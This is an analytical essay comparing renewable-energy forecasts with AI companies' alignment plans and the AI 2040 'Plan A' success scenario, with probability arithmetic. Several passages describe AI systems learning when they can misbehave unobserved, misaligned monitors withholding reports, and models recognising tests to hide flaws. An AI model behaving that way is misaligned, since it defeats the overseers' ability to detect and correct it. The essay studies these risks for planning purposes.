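CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015) reports that Greenpeace's 2010 scenario for wind capacity almost exactly matched actual growth up to 2015, and that its results for solar were even more striking. RenewEconomy's *Graph of the Day* describes a comparison by Meister Consultants Group of projections made over 15 years by the IEA, the American government's energy statisticians and others. In that comparison, only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's,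 came close to the actual growth in solar and wind.

A well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra, discussed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, shows a pattern in the IEA's errors. Year after year, the IEA's central scenario showed annual solar installations staying roughly level. As installations rose, the IEA raised its starting point to match but drew another nearly flat line from there. In 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the scenario projected that the world would add less solar capacity each year until at least 2035 than it had added in 2013. By 2024 the world was adding more than ten times the 2013 amount.

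The IEA could reply that this scenario showed what would follow from policies governments had already adopted or announced, and wasn't a forecast. Governments went on to adopt more, which accounts for some of the gap, but repeating the same flat line after every rise looks more like a failure to learn. Arnold's puzzle-solvers showed the same kind of failure in the other direction. The agency later made large corrections. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* (Gabbatiss, 2022) found that the agency expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years before. The IEA has also revised its forecasts downwards, and in *Renewable electricity* it cut expected growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5%.

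So a scenario chosen because people wanted it can be much more accurate than a cautious projection from an expert body. Lowering Greenpeace's figures to correct for wishful thinking would have made them less accurate.

Greenpeace's success with solar power does not show that working back from a wanted future is a good way to forecast. If growth exceeds nearly everyone's expectations, the highest figure will look best, whatever method produced it. For carbon capture, the highest figures were the least accurate. A scenario that has to reach 100% renewable energy needs fast growth in solar power whether or not panels are getting cheaper, so part of Greenpeace's success may have been luck. But Greenpeace did have evidence that costs were falling, and may have read it better than the IEA did. To find out how much the method contributed, researchers would have to collect wanted scenarios for many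 technologies, including nuclear power and hydrogen cars, before knowing which had succeeded.

Greenpeace's 2015 scenario, which led to a world running entirely on renewable energy by 2050, was also right about a step rather than the outcome. It shows that a plan's most visible step can go better than almost anyone predicted while the plan as a whole remains far from success. In its own review, Greenpeace (2026) notes that wind generation has tripled since 2015 and that wind and solar now supply 15% of the world's electricity, but accepts that progress elsewhere is lacking. Deng and colleagues estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, but total emissions still rose.

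The difference between solar panels and carbon capture probably has more to do with the technologies than with how much anyone wanted them. Factories make panels by the million, each generation is cheaper than the last, and customers buy them to save money. A carbon capture plant is a large, expensive project, and few people will pay to bury carbon dioxide unless a government makes them.

Plans for AI contain steps of both kinds. Automated tests and monitoring software are cheap to repeat, and companies have commercial reasons to improve them, so they might advance faster than cautious people expect. An international agreement to slow down has no such commercial support. A plan to build very capable systems first and rely on them to solve alignment afterwards has the same structure as emitting carbon dioxide now and removing it later. The comparison with climate is weaker for measuring progress.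 Climate scientists know roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and they can check emissions every year. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of a carbon budget, so a plan can fall far behind without anyone being able to tell. They also have no model that can show a plan would work if people carried out every step, so an AI success scenario usually establishes less than a mitigation pathway does.

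## What AI companies' safety plans assume

The leading AI companies have published many documents about how they intend to make very capable systems safe. Some work back from success, some list research projects, and some set rules for when the company may release a model. Useful questions about each document are what outcome the company wants, which steps it argues for and which it stipulates (assumes without forecasting whether they will happen), whether it gives probabilities, and what the company would do if a step failed. The answers show only what the company was willing to publish, and its staff may privately be more or less hopeful.

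### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was setting up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it help align more capable systems.

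OpenAI explained the first half in some detail. AI systems would help people judge work that was too hard for them to assess alone. Researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model, and would deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their tests caught them. OpenAI mostly assumed the second half. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with one of the team's two leaders, the host described this half as using the automated researcher "to solve the rest of the problem".

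Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success wasn't guaranteed. They were optimistic because some ideas had worked in early experiments, researchers had better ways to measure progress, and many of the problems could be studied on existing models. These are reasonable grounds for expecting progress, but they don't explain why four years would be enough. The announcement also gave no probability of success.

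In a footnote, OpenAI added that solving the problem included convincing other experts that the team had solved it, which would have made it harder to loosen the definition of success later. The team hoped that even if it fell short of very high confidence, its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately". OpenAI did not promise to stop building more capable systems in that case.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. The company had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would be 2%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing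 power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

So the plan failed because people didn't carry it out, and P(C) is the chance that they would. That failure is almost no evidence about P(S | C), the chance that the research would have succeeded with the promised time and resources. Anyone who judged the plan in 2023 only by the quality of its research ideas would have ignored P(C). Wishful thinking about the research also doesn't explain the missing computing power very well, since OpenAI had profitable uses for the same chips.

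OpenAI continued to pursue automated research after the team ended. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that the company might "totally fail". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal by its own metrics. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research staff were by then using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

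The 2023 plan's hopes for automated research therefore look much more reasonable now. But the definition of the intern covers only the work it can do, not whether it should be trusted. Engadget notes that the announcement came a day after OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misalignment. An automated researcher can also make AI more capable as readily as it can make it safer, so faster research may not leave alignment any further ahead.

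### Preparing for three levels of difficulty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three kinds of scenario in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In optimistic ones, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a big scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves and so should not build one.

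Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios because it thought research would make the most difference there. This is a sound reason even if they are unlikely. Anthropic called the whole range plausible and gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the essay whether Anthropic expected alignment to succeed.

In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic planned to collect evidence that safety methods don't work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. This would help only if somebody recognised the scenario in time and the institutions acted. Anthropic acknowledged that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so it proposed to act as if it might be in a bad scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. However, it more or less assumed that the institutions would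 act.

### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is much closer to a pure backcast. It lists what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to accomplish for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it in a personal capacity and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman divided the work into three periods. Before AI can replace people in remote jobs, the company keeps up with the most capable developers, largely solves alignment for the first systems that can replace them, and builds safeguards that would hold even if a system tried to do harm. Once the company has such systems, they do much of the research on aligning far more capable ones. He gave the company no tasks for the final period, when AI is broadly superhuman, because he hoped legitimate public institutions would be making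 the important decisions by then.

Bowman began with seven assumptions and said that none was certain. They are mostly reasons to worry, such as that human-level AI will probably arrive this decade if it is possible at all, and that careless use of it could be extraordinarily destructive. They explain why anyone needs a plan. The plan's critical assumptions are among the tasks further down:

- By the end of the middle period, developers have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment, or a nearly as difficult substitute such as making systems that reliably accept correction.
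- Automated researchers are trustworthy enough to do most of that work.
- The middle period, which Bowman thought might end abruptly, lasts long enough for them to finish.
- Widely trusted outside organisations exist to judge a company's safety claims, although Anthropic can do little to create them.

Bowman didn't estimate how likely any of these were. He presented the claim that the company "will need to have" solved alignment as a condition for success, not a forecast. He did think a perfect solution was unlikely even for the earlier and easier systems, as was the best possible outcome for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The plan therefore depends on automated researchers achieving for harder systems what he didn't expect people to achieve for easier ones.

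One critic replied that Bowman had named no concrete research bets for solving alignment perfectly, and that the few that exist would probably fail. The critic preferred to aim for AI systems that are about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to take over the work on alignment, followed by several years in which nobody builds anything much smarter. This plan doesn't require a perfect solution quickly, but the delay would require cooperation from competitors and governments, whose behavior is at least as hard to forecast as the research.

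### Google DeepMind's assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's research on preventing severe harm from AI. They are unusually clear about their assumptions and how each one affects the plan. They think that AI may greatly exceed human abilities, that powerful systems may arrive by 2030, and that AI may speed up its own development. Each of these would make the work harder, so it is prudent to prepare for them even if they turn out to be false.

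They also assume "approximate continuity", which makes the work easier. Under this assumption, AI's general abilities won't suddenly leap ahead while developers gradually add computing power and research effort, although progress may still be very fast in calendar time. Researchers can then test their methods on each generation of systems and correct mistakes before the next. Shah and colleagues think they would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity. They argue for continuity from past technologies and the record of AI progress rather than simply stipulating it.

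A safety method can fail suddenly even if abilities grow smoothly. Suppose that systems get slightly better each month at working out what their overseers can check. For a long time this changes nothing. Then one month a system can reliably tell when it can misbehave without being caught, and tests that had always worked stop working, even though its abilities improved only slightly that month.

Developers first try to train a system to have the intended goals. In case that fails, they also monitor it and restrict what it can access. If training works 80% of the time and monitoring catches 80% of the failures, the plan works 96% of the time. But if both depend on the same mistaken belief about how AI systems behave, monitoring could miss every failure, and the figure could be as low as 80%. Shah and colleagues raise one version of this problem, in which the AI systems doing the monitoring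 are also misaligned and choose not to report what they see.

Google's researchers call their approach a research agenda and a roadmap, not a solution. It doesn't cover new dangers from superintelligence, harms that arise from many people and systems interacting, or governance, which they consider at least as important. Even if it succeeded completely, the overall chance of a good outcome would therefore remain uncertain. Their summary of the approach gives no probability of success and doesn't explain what Google would do if neither the training nor the monitoring was good enough in time.

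### When the safeguards aren't ready

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks, which link their precautions to what their models can do. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company is supposed to have particular protections in place before releasing it. A company can adopt a framework like this without assuming that alignment will succeed, but it needs a plan in case a model becomes dangerous before the protections are ready, and the simplest plan is to stop.

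Bowman included preparations for a pause in his checklist, noting that a pause could last indefinitely and threaten the company's survival. In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The version of its framework in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

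The institute adds that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support slowing or pausing development in some circumstances. But the main companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on identical terms that outsiders could verify, and no company has promised to stop first. The institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety group. The institute can't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

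Estimates of success depend on whether the company would wait for safeguards, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the safeguards are ready when a dangerous model is, and that releasing the model without them has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If the company always waits, it causes no disaster in this way. If it never waits, the chance of disaster is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. If it waits half the time, the chance is 6%. Even someone who knew everything about the research couldn't choose between these figures without knowing how willing the company is to stop.

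Opinions differ on whether weaker pledges are worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Both may be right. If Anthropic was never going to keep the old pledge, dropping it made readers' estimates more accurate without making the world more dangerous, but if the pledge had some chance of working, dropping it removed a fallback. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that governments don't yet have a durable replacement.

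### Goals with dates

Anthropic's new framework requires the company to publish safety goals, usually with target dates. Most entries in the table come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026. None come from Google DeepMind, whose researchers preferred methods they could put into use quickly when needed.

| Goal | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Team disbanded in 2024; problem unsolved |
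| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own metrics |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Pending |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: interpretability that reliably detects most problems in models | 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic: prototypes of a highly secure research environment and of a way to verify model outputs | May 2026, moved to September | Broadly met |
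| Anthropic: automated search for weaknesses that outdoes its outside testers | January 2027 | Met early, by October 2026 |
| Anthropic: alignment audits and other checks that Claude follows its constitution, the company's account of how it should behave | Before AI can automate the work of top research teams | Partly done, then retired in October 2026 |
| Anthropic: policy proposal on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Pending |
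| Anthropic: automated investigation of cyber attacks that use its products | January 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic: comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development | January 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic: policy options for controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic: a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | July 2027 | Pending |

The companies themselves decided which goals they had met, but some of the evidence is good. Anthropic said in advance that its automated search for weaknesses should find more than its "bug bounties", in which it pays outsiders to get past its protections against biological weapons. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of protections. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

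Anthropic has met its target dates much more reliably than the builders of railways and dams in Flyvbjerg's database. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic's goals were small, took months rather than years, and mostly depended on the company's own decisions. Its record therefore gives little reason to expect a scientific discovery to arrive on time.

Anthropic retired the only goal that was directly about whether its models are aligned. Under that goal, it had kept its constitution up to date and begun to report how well its models follow the constitution. It had also tested its arguments for alignment against deliberately misaligned models, though less than it had intended. It had checked a sample of training data against the constitution, but stopped routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals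 would be most useful. For now, its only remaining alignment promise is to update the public constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a newer one.

This may be sensible, since nobody can schedule a discovery. But a company is likely to fill its roadmap with goals it can schedule, whether or not those are the goals that matter most for success. Someone who sees a list of completed tasks could easily conclude that alignment itself is on track.

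Targets are also easy to mistake for forecasts. In the April 2025 essay that announced the interpretability goal for 2027, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on researchers being able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. The goal sets a slightly lower standard than the bet, but its date is at least three years earlier. Anthropic's roadmap combines target and forecast in one sentence: "We hope and expect to meet these targets on time or ahead of schedule". The company thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then, though the security improvements aren't due until July.

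### Safety cases

Companies increasingly plan to use safety cases to justify releasing their models. Shah and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and oil rigs. Whoever writes a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each.

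Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety argument for alignment. A developer can argue that the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, that people would notice and stop it, that training gave it the right goals, or that researchers understand its workings well enough to certify it. In 2025 they thought the first argument suited existing models but might soon stop applying. They were still far from certifying a system by understanding it. A developer therefore has to move from the first argument, which is the easiest to make, to harder ones as its models improve.

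Writing a safety case is a bit like backcasting, because the writers start with the conclusion that a system is safe and then look for support for it. If Koehler was right that treating a claim as true makes people notice evidence for it, the writers will tend to become more confident as they work, even if the system is dangerous.

Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the aircraft, completed the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the government in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as a paperwork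 exercise, and the contractor left about 40% of the hazards it had listed unresolved. Haddon-Cave still thought the method was worth keeping, but suggested calling the documents "risk cases".

Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of complex systems at MIT, argued in 2011 that trying to show a system is safe is part of the problem, because people with that goal look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also noted that little research had tested whether safety cases prevent accidents.

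AI companies have adopted some of this advice. Bowman describes a team at Anthropic whose job is to be sceptical of any safety claim the company is about to rely on, and says the team has to stay close to the research without taking part in it. Shah and colleagues recommend that testers try to prove a plan's assumptions false, and that people who didn't build the protections against misuse do the testing. Neither arrangement makes the testers independent of the company that wants to release the model.

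Weak tests are also a problem, and one that more sceptical testers can't fully solve. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) explains that developers rely heavily on searching for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. How reassuring this is depends on how good the search is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If a test would catch the flaw half the time, a clean result reduces the chance to 11%. If the model can usually recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches the flaw only one time in twenty, a clean result reduces the chance to about 19%. The safety case would show a passed test either way. Finding nothing in Anthropic's check of its training data might likewise mean that the data were fine or that the check was weak.

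### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies. In the July 2026 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. This was the companies' weakest area. Panellists called their efforts "entirely inadequate" and criticised them for relying on spotting bad behaviour, which is not the same as preventing it.

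The grades combine a company's strategy with its internal monitoring, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers, so they don't measure planning alone. The institute also organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and elsewhere in the index it scores companies on whether they endorsed that statement, which means it isn't a neutral judge. Panellists who think catastrophe is likely may grade harshly, for the same reason that people in the experiments on severe outcomes overestimated the risk.

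Even if the grades are fair, they can't be converted into a probability of failure, because that also depends on how hard alignment is. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, alignment is easy and a company with a poor plan would succeed anyway, while in its pessimistic scenario even a company with an A would fail. The grades are evidence that people outside the companies read the plans closely and did not find them convincing.

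### Hope, business or evidence

As with late projects, a company may sound too hopeful about alignment for reasons other than wishful thinking. For example, the Superalignment announcement ended by inviting applications and telling readers that the problem was tractable, which could help recruit people whether or not it was true. A company may also have good evidence for its optimism.

The institute's panel leans towards seeing the companies' reassurances as public relations. It found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match how their companies behave commercially or what they say about proposed laws. David Krueger, one of the panellists, says chief executives still aren't telling people how urgent the risk is or how unprepared they are. If he is right, the reassurances are closer to strategic misrepresentation than to bias.

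Commercial pressure also explains the weaker pause pledges better than wishful thinking does. A company that was sure its safeguards would be ready would lose little by promising to stop if they weren't. Giving up the promise suggests that the company thought it might have to keep it. A more innocent explanation is that the company came to think the old rules would stop models that weren't dangerous. Bowman had warned in 2024 that a clearly unwarranted pause would be very costly and damage Anthropic's credibility.

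Researchers at the same company also disagree about how hard alignment is. In his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, wrote that current models were fairly well aligned, but that the hardest problems had yet to appear because people can still check most of what today's systems do. Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, wrote early in 2026 that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable, partly because audits were finding less bad behaviour in newer models.

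Both men have the same employer and presumably both want alignment to succeed, so neither incentives nor desire easily explains why their estimates differ. They seem to disagree about how much people can learn about systems they can't check from good behaviour in systems they can. Leike's optimism also survived his public break with OpenAI, so he wasn't just repeating a company line. Incentives or desire could still have raised both men's estimates by the same amount, and comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal it.

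Some of what the companies publish is hard to explain as either simple wishful thinking or good public relations. On Anthropic's alignment research blog, researchers discuss the goal of understanding alignment well enough to be confident that a training process has worked. They write that "it's unlikely that we'll succeed to an adequate degree in time", and even less likely that they will know if they have. Someone could accept this forecast and still think that a system will probably be aligned, because the forecast is about knowing whether it is. But a developer in that position would be releasing its most capable models without being able to tell whether they are aligned.

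Selection could make the companies too hopeful even if nobody in them is fooling themselves. People who think alignment is hopeless, or that building advanced AI is reckless, mostly don't apply for jobs at companies that build it, and some who change their minds leave. Those who remain tend to be the people who started with the highest estimates of success. They could debate the question openly, as Anthropic's researchers evidently do, and still settle on an average estimate that is too high.

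## Theories of victory and success scenarios for AI

A company's safety plan covers only that company, but whether advanced AI goes well also depends on competitors and governments. Several groups have therefore written plans for the whole world, and these plans start from a successful outcome more openly than company plans do.

Katzke and Bullock ask for a safe end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. They argue that planning against one danger at a time can backfire, because a measure that makes one disaster less likely may make another more likely. Organisations may also be working towards incompatible futures without noticing. If each described the future it wants, they could at least see where they disagree.

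Delaney and colleagues discuss three candidate theories of victory. Under a moratorium, countries agree not to develop AI beyond some threshold. Under an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Under "defensive acceleration", governments and developers favour protective uses of AI, such as cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack. A leviathan might prevent takeover by a misaligned system but still concentrate power in a small group, which Delaney and colleagues also count as a severe risk.

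### A number for the end state but not for the strategy

Katzke and Bullock want the expected time before an AI catastrophe to be several hundred or several thousand years. If it is 1,000 years and the risk is constant, the chance of catastrophe in any given century is about 10%. People could therefore, in principle, argue about whether a proposed end state is safe enough. But Katzke and Bullock require only that the strategy be plausible, and they don't give a number for that.

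Their example of an implausible strategy is persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. All three candidates are more plausible than that. They consider a moratorium plausible even though it would need unprecedented global coordination. They also consider a leviathan plausible, at least in futures where people have worked out how to control very capable AI, which is arguably the hardest part of the plan. These judgments are enough for deciding which strategies deserve more study, and they don't choose between the three. But readers can't tell whether they would give a moratorium a 30% chance or a 1% chance.

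In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs less goodwill. They argued that a country that sought dominance through AI would invite sabotage from its rivals, ranging from cyber attacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat can deter everyone from trying. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. How plausible it is depends on forecasts of whether rivals would notice the project in time and be willing to attack it. A government can make both more likely, but it can't simply decide that they will happen.

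### The path in AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040* (July 2026) is a much more detailed plan, written as a year-by-year story by the AI Futures Project, which has also published probabilities for it. The nonprofit's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, was widely read and ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team calls the new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

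In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence around 2030. AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. The two countries pause the training of new AI systems, declare where their AI chips are, and send inspectors into each other's data centres. Most other countries join. Research restarts in 2030, more slowly and almost entirely in public, so companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable and concentrate on alignment. They resume in 2040 and allow superintelligence. Until then, the plan relies on containing AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

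Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains which parts the team made up and which it tried to predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he says America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a detailed guide to the scenario and its supplements, the plan's effects are also meant as predictions. These rules divide the main steps roughly as follows.

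| Step | How the team means it |
|---|---|
| AI dominates the 2028 election | Forecast |
| The American president proposes a deal in 2029 | Stipulated |
| China accepts | Forecast, given the offer |
| Inspectors account for all but about 1% of AI chips | Forecast, given the deal |
| America keeps to the deal and opens up its AI research | Stipulated |
| Other countries keep to it | Forecast, given the inspections |
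| The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Forecast, given the deal |
| Alignment becomes a science by 2038 | Forecast of what the extra time achieves |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Partly a storytelling choice |

Even the date in the title is only partly a forecast, as the last row shows. That row comes from Alexander, who says that superintelligence follows so soon after people hand over authority to AI "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs of 2040 said they needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

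Almost every forecast in the table assumes that the stipulated steps have happened. A reader convinced by all of them would learn a lot about P(S | C), the chance of success if America carries out the plan, but almost nothing about how likely America is to carry it out.

This is a sensible way to write for an American president, because an adviser can recommend a treaty without estimating the chance that the president will take the advice. But an engineer deciding whether to spend three years building inspection equipment needs that estimate, because the equipment may be of little use without a treaty.

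The split is harder to maintain in the later years. Alexander admits that readers may doubt whether American politics would make good use of genius-level AI, and says the team's "excuse" is that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and politicians see which policies work. That turns a stipulated step into a difficult forecast about technology. The team leaves other steps open. Replying to a critique titled *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one member wrote that beyond the core rules, the world's nations would have to "muddle through" case by case.

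The team's record gives some reason to take its forecasts about AI seriously. Hamamoto reports that when the team graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The forecast was too fast, but it was closer than many forecasters have come. The record is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to an offer that no American president has made.

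The deal may also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research, but the scenario's president doesn't propose the deal until 2029. By Kokotajlo's estimate, there is about an even chance that the race would already have entered its most dangerous stage. The scenario follows the dates of Thomas Larsen, who led the project and expected slower progress.

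### The odds

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the team gives Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening. Even then, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is therefore:

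Low end: 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4%

High end: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

The low end combines one person's estimate of adoption with another's estimate of catastrophe. In August 2026 a host at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%. Kokotajlo's figures alone give a result of about 15%.

Hamamoto takes somewhat gloomier figures from a supplement to the scenario. Five of the authors put the chance that Plan A is adopted at 3–15%, and the individual authors give it a 70–81% chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI. Multiplying these gives a 2–12% chance of both. The podcast's range for adoption may be higher because it includes anything similar to Plan A, or because opinions had changed. A 15% chance of total catastrophe is harder to reconcile with a 19–30% chance of takeover, unless the authors think people could survive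 some takeovers in reasonable shape.

These figures leave out good outcomes without Plan A, so none of them is the overall chance that AI goes well. The supplement provides enough information to estimate that chance roughly. The outcome estimates in the table below are by Eli Lifland, a co-author, who says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. The last column multiplies the midpoint of each range of odds by his estimate of the chance of a great future.

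| What America does | Odds it happens | Avoids takeover | Great future | Share of overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% | 3.8 points |
| Plan B: sabotage China's AI, use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% | 2.9 points |
| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% | 4.1 points |
| Plan C: the leading company slows down a little | 10–20% | 40% | 20% | 3.0 points |
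| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% | 3.8 points |

These add up to about an 18% chance of a great future. The midpoints leave roughly a tenth of the probability for everything else, including an indefinite shutdown, which the team thinks might be better than Plan A. The sum is only an illustration, because it mixes one person's outcomes with five people's odds. In it, Plan A gets 9% of the probability and accounts for only about a fifth of the chance of a great future. The race, which the team considers atrocious, accounts for just as much because it is much more likely to happen.

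"Avoiding catastrophe" is also a weaker standard than achieving a "great future". By Lifland's estimates, Plan A has a 30% chance of avoiding takeover without leading to a great future. One such outcome would be a dictatorship in which the dictator controlled obedient AI.

Kokotajlo distinguishes the probability of solving alignment if a plan is carried out well from the overall probability of solving it. Asked whether researchers will solve alignment given enough time, he answered "Yes, probably", provided that people carry out Plan A really well. His overall view was "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time".

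### If the deal breaks down

The deal has to last about eleven years. As precedents, Alexander mentions the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before collapsing in the 2020s, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone who appears to be one of Plan A's authors estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040.

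Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worries that a deal to slow AI development would leave the world worse off than no deal if it later collapsed. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, then race with far more computing power than before. Davidson compares this extra computing power to dry tinder. He adds that without the deal, a shortage of computing power might have prevented a sudden leap to superintelligence.

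Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He guesses that ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the power about ten times as fast. At the faster rate, a stage that would have taken a year would take five weeks. The team proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy, with kill switches that each side could trigger. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could seize them.

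In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the blogger Peter McCluskey doubts that speed is the main danger. He expects the risk to depend more on how much people know about alignment when the race begins, and they would have learned a lot during the years of slowdown. The strength of this argument probably depends on when the deal fails. If it collapsed in 2031, there would be more computing power but little extra knowledge, whereas by 2038 researchers might have learned enough to make up for the faster race.

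The published odds are hard to reconcile with a serious danger of this kind. Suppose the deal breaks down half the time and is perfectly safe when it lasts. For the total chance of catastrophe to be 15%, the chance after a breakdown can't exceed 30%. Yet Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo gives people only a 10% chance of avoiding takeover if they race from the start.

Most breakdowns might be mild or late, or the kill switches might work. Alternatively, Kokotajlo's 15% may apply only if the deal lasts. In that case, if racing after a breakdown is as dangerous as he thinks racing now would be, the chance of catastrophe under Plan A rises from 15% to more than 50%, and the range of 4–17% falls to about 2–10%. Someone who thinks the race has a better than even chance of ending well, as one of his co-authors does, would then have reason to oppose the plan.

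### The missing politics

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it left out most of the politics. The scenario requires American leaders to accept by 2028 that AI is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The commenter wrote that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. The commenter also asked why a government alarmed about powerful and unpopular companies wouldn't take them over, since the simplest and most drastic promise tends to win elections.

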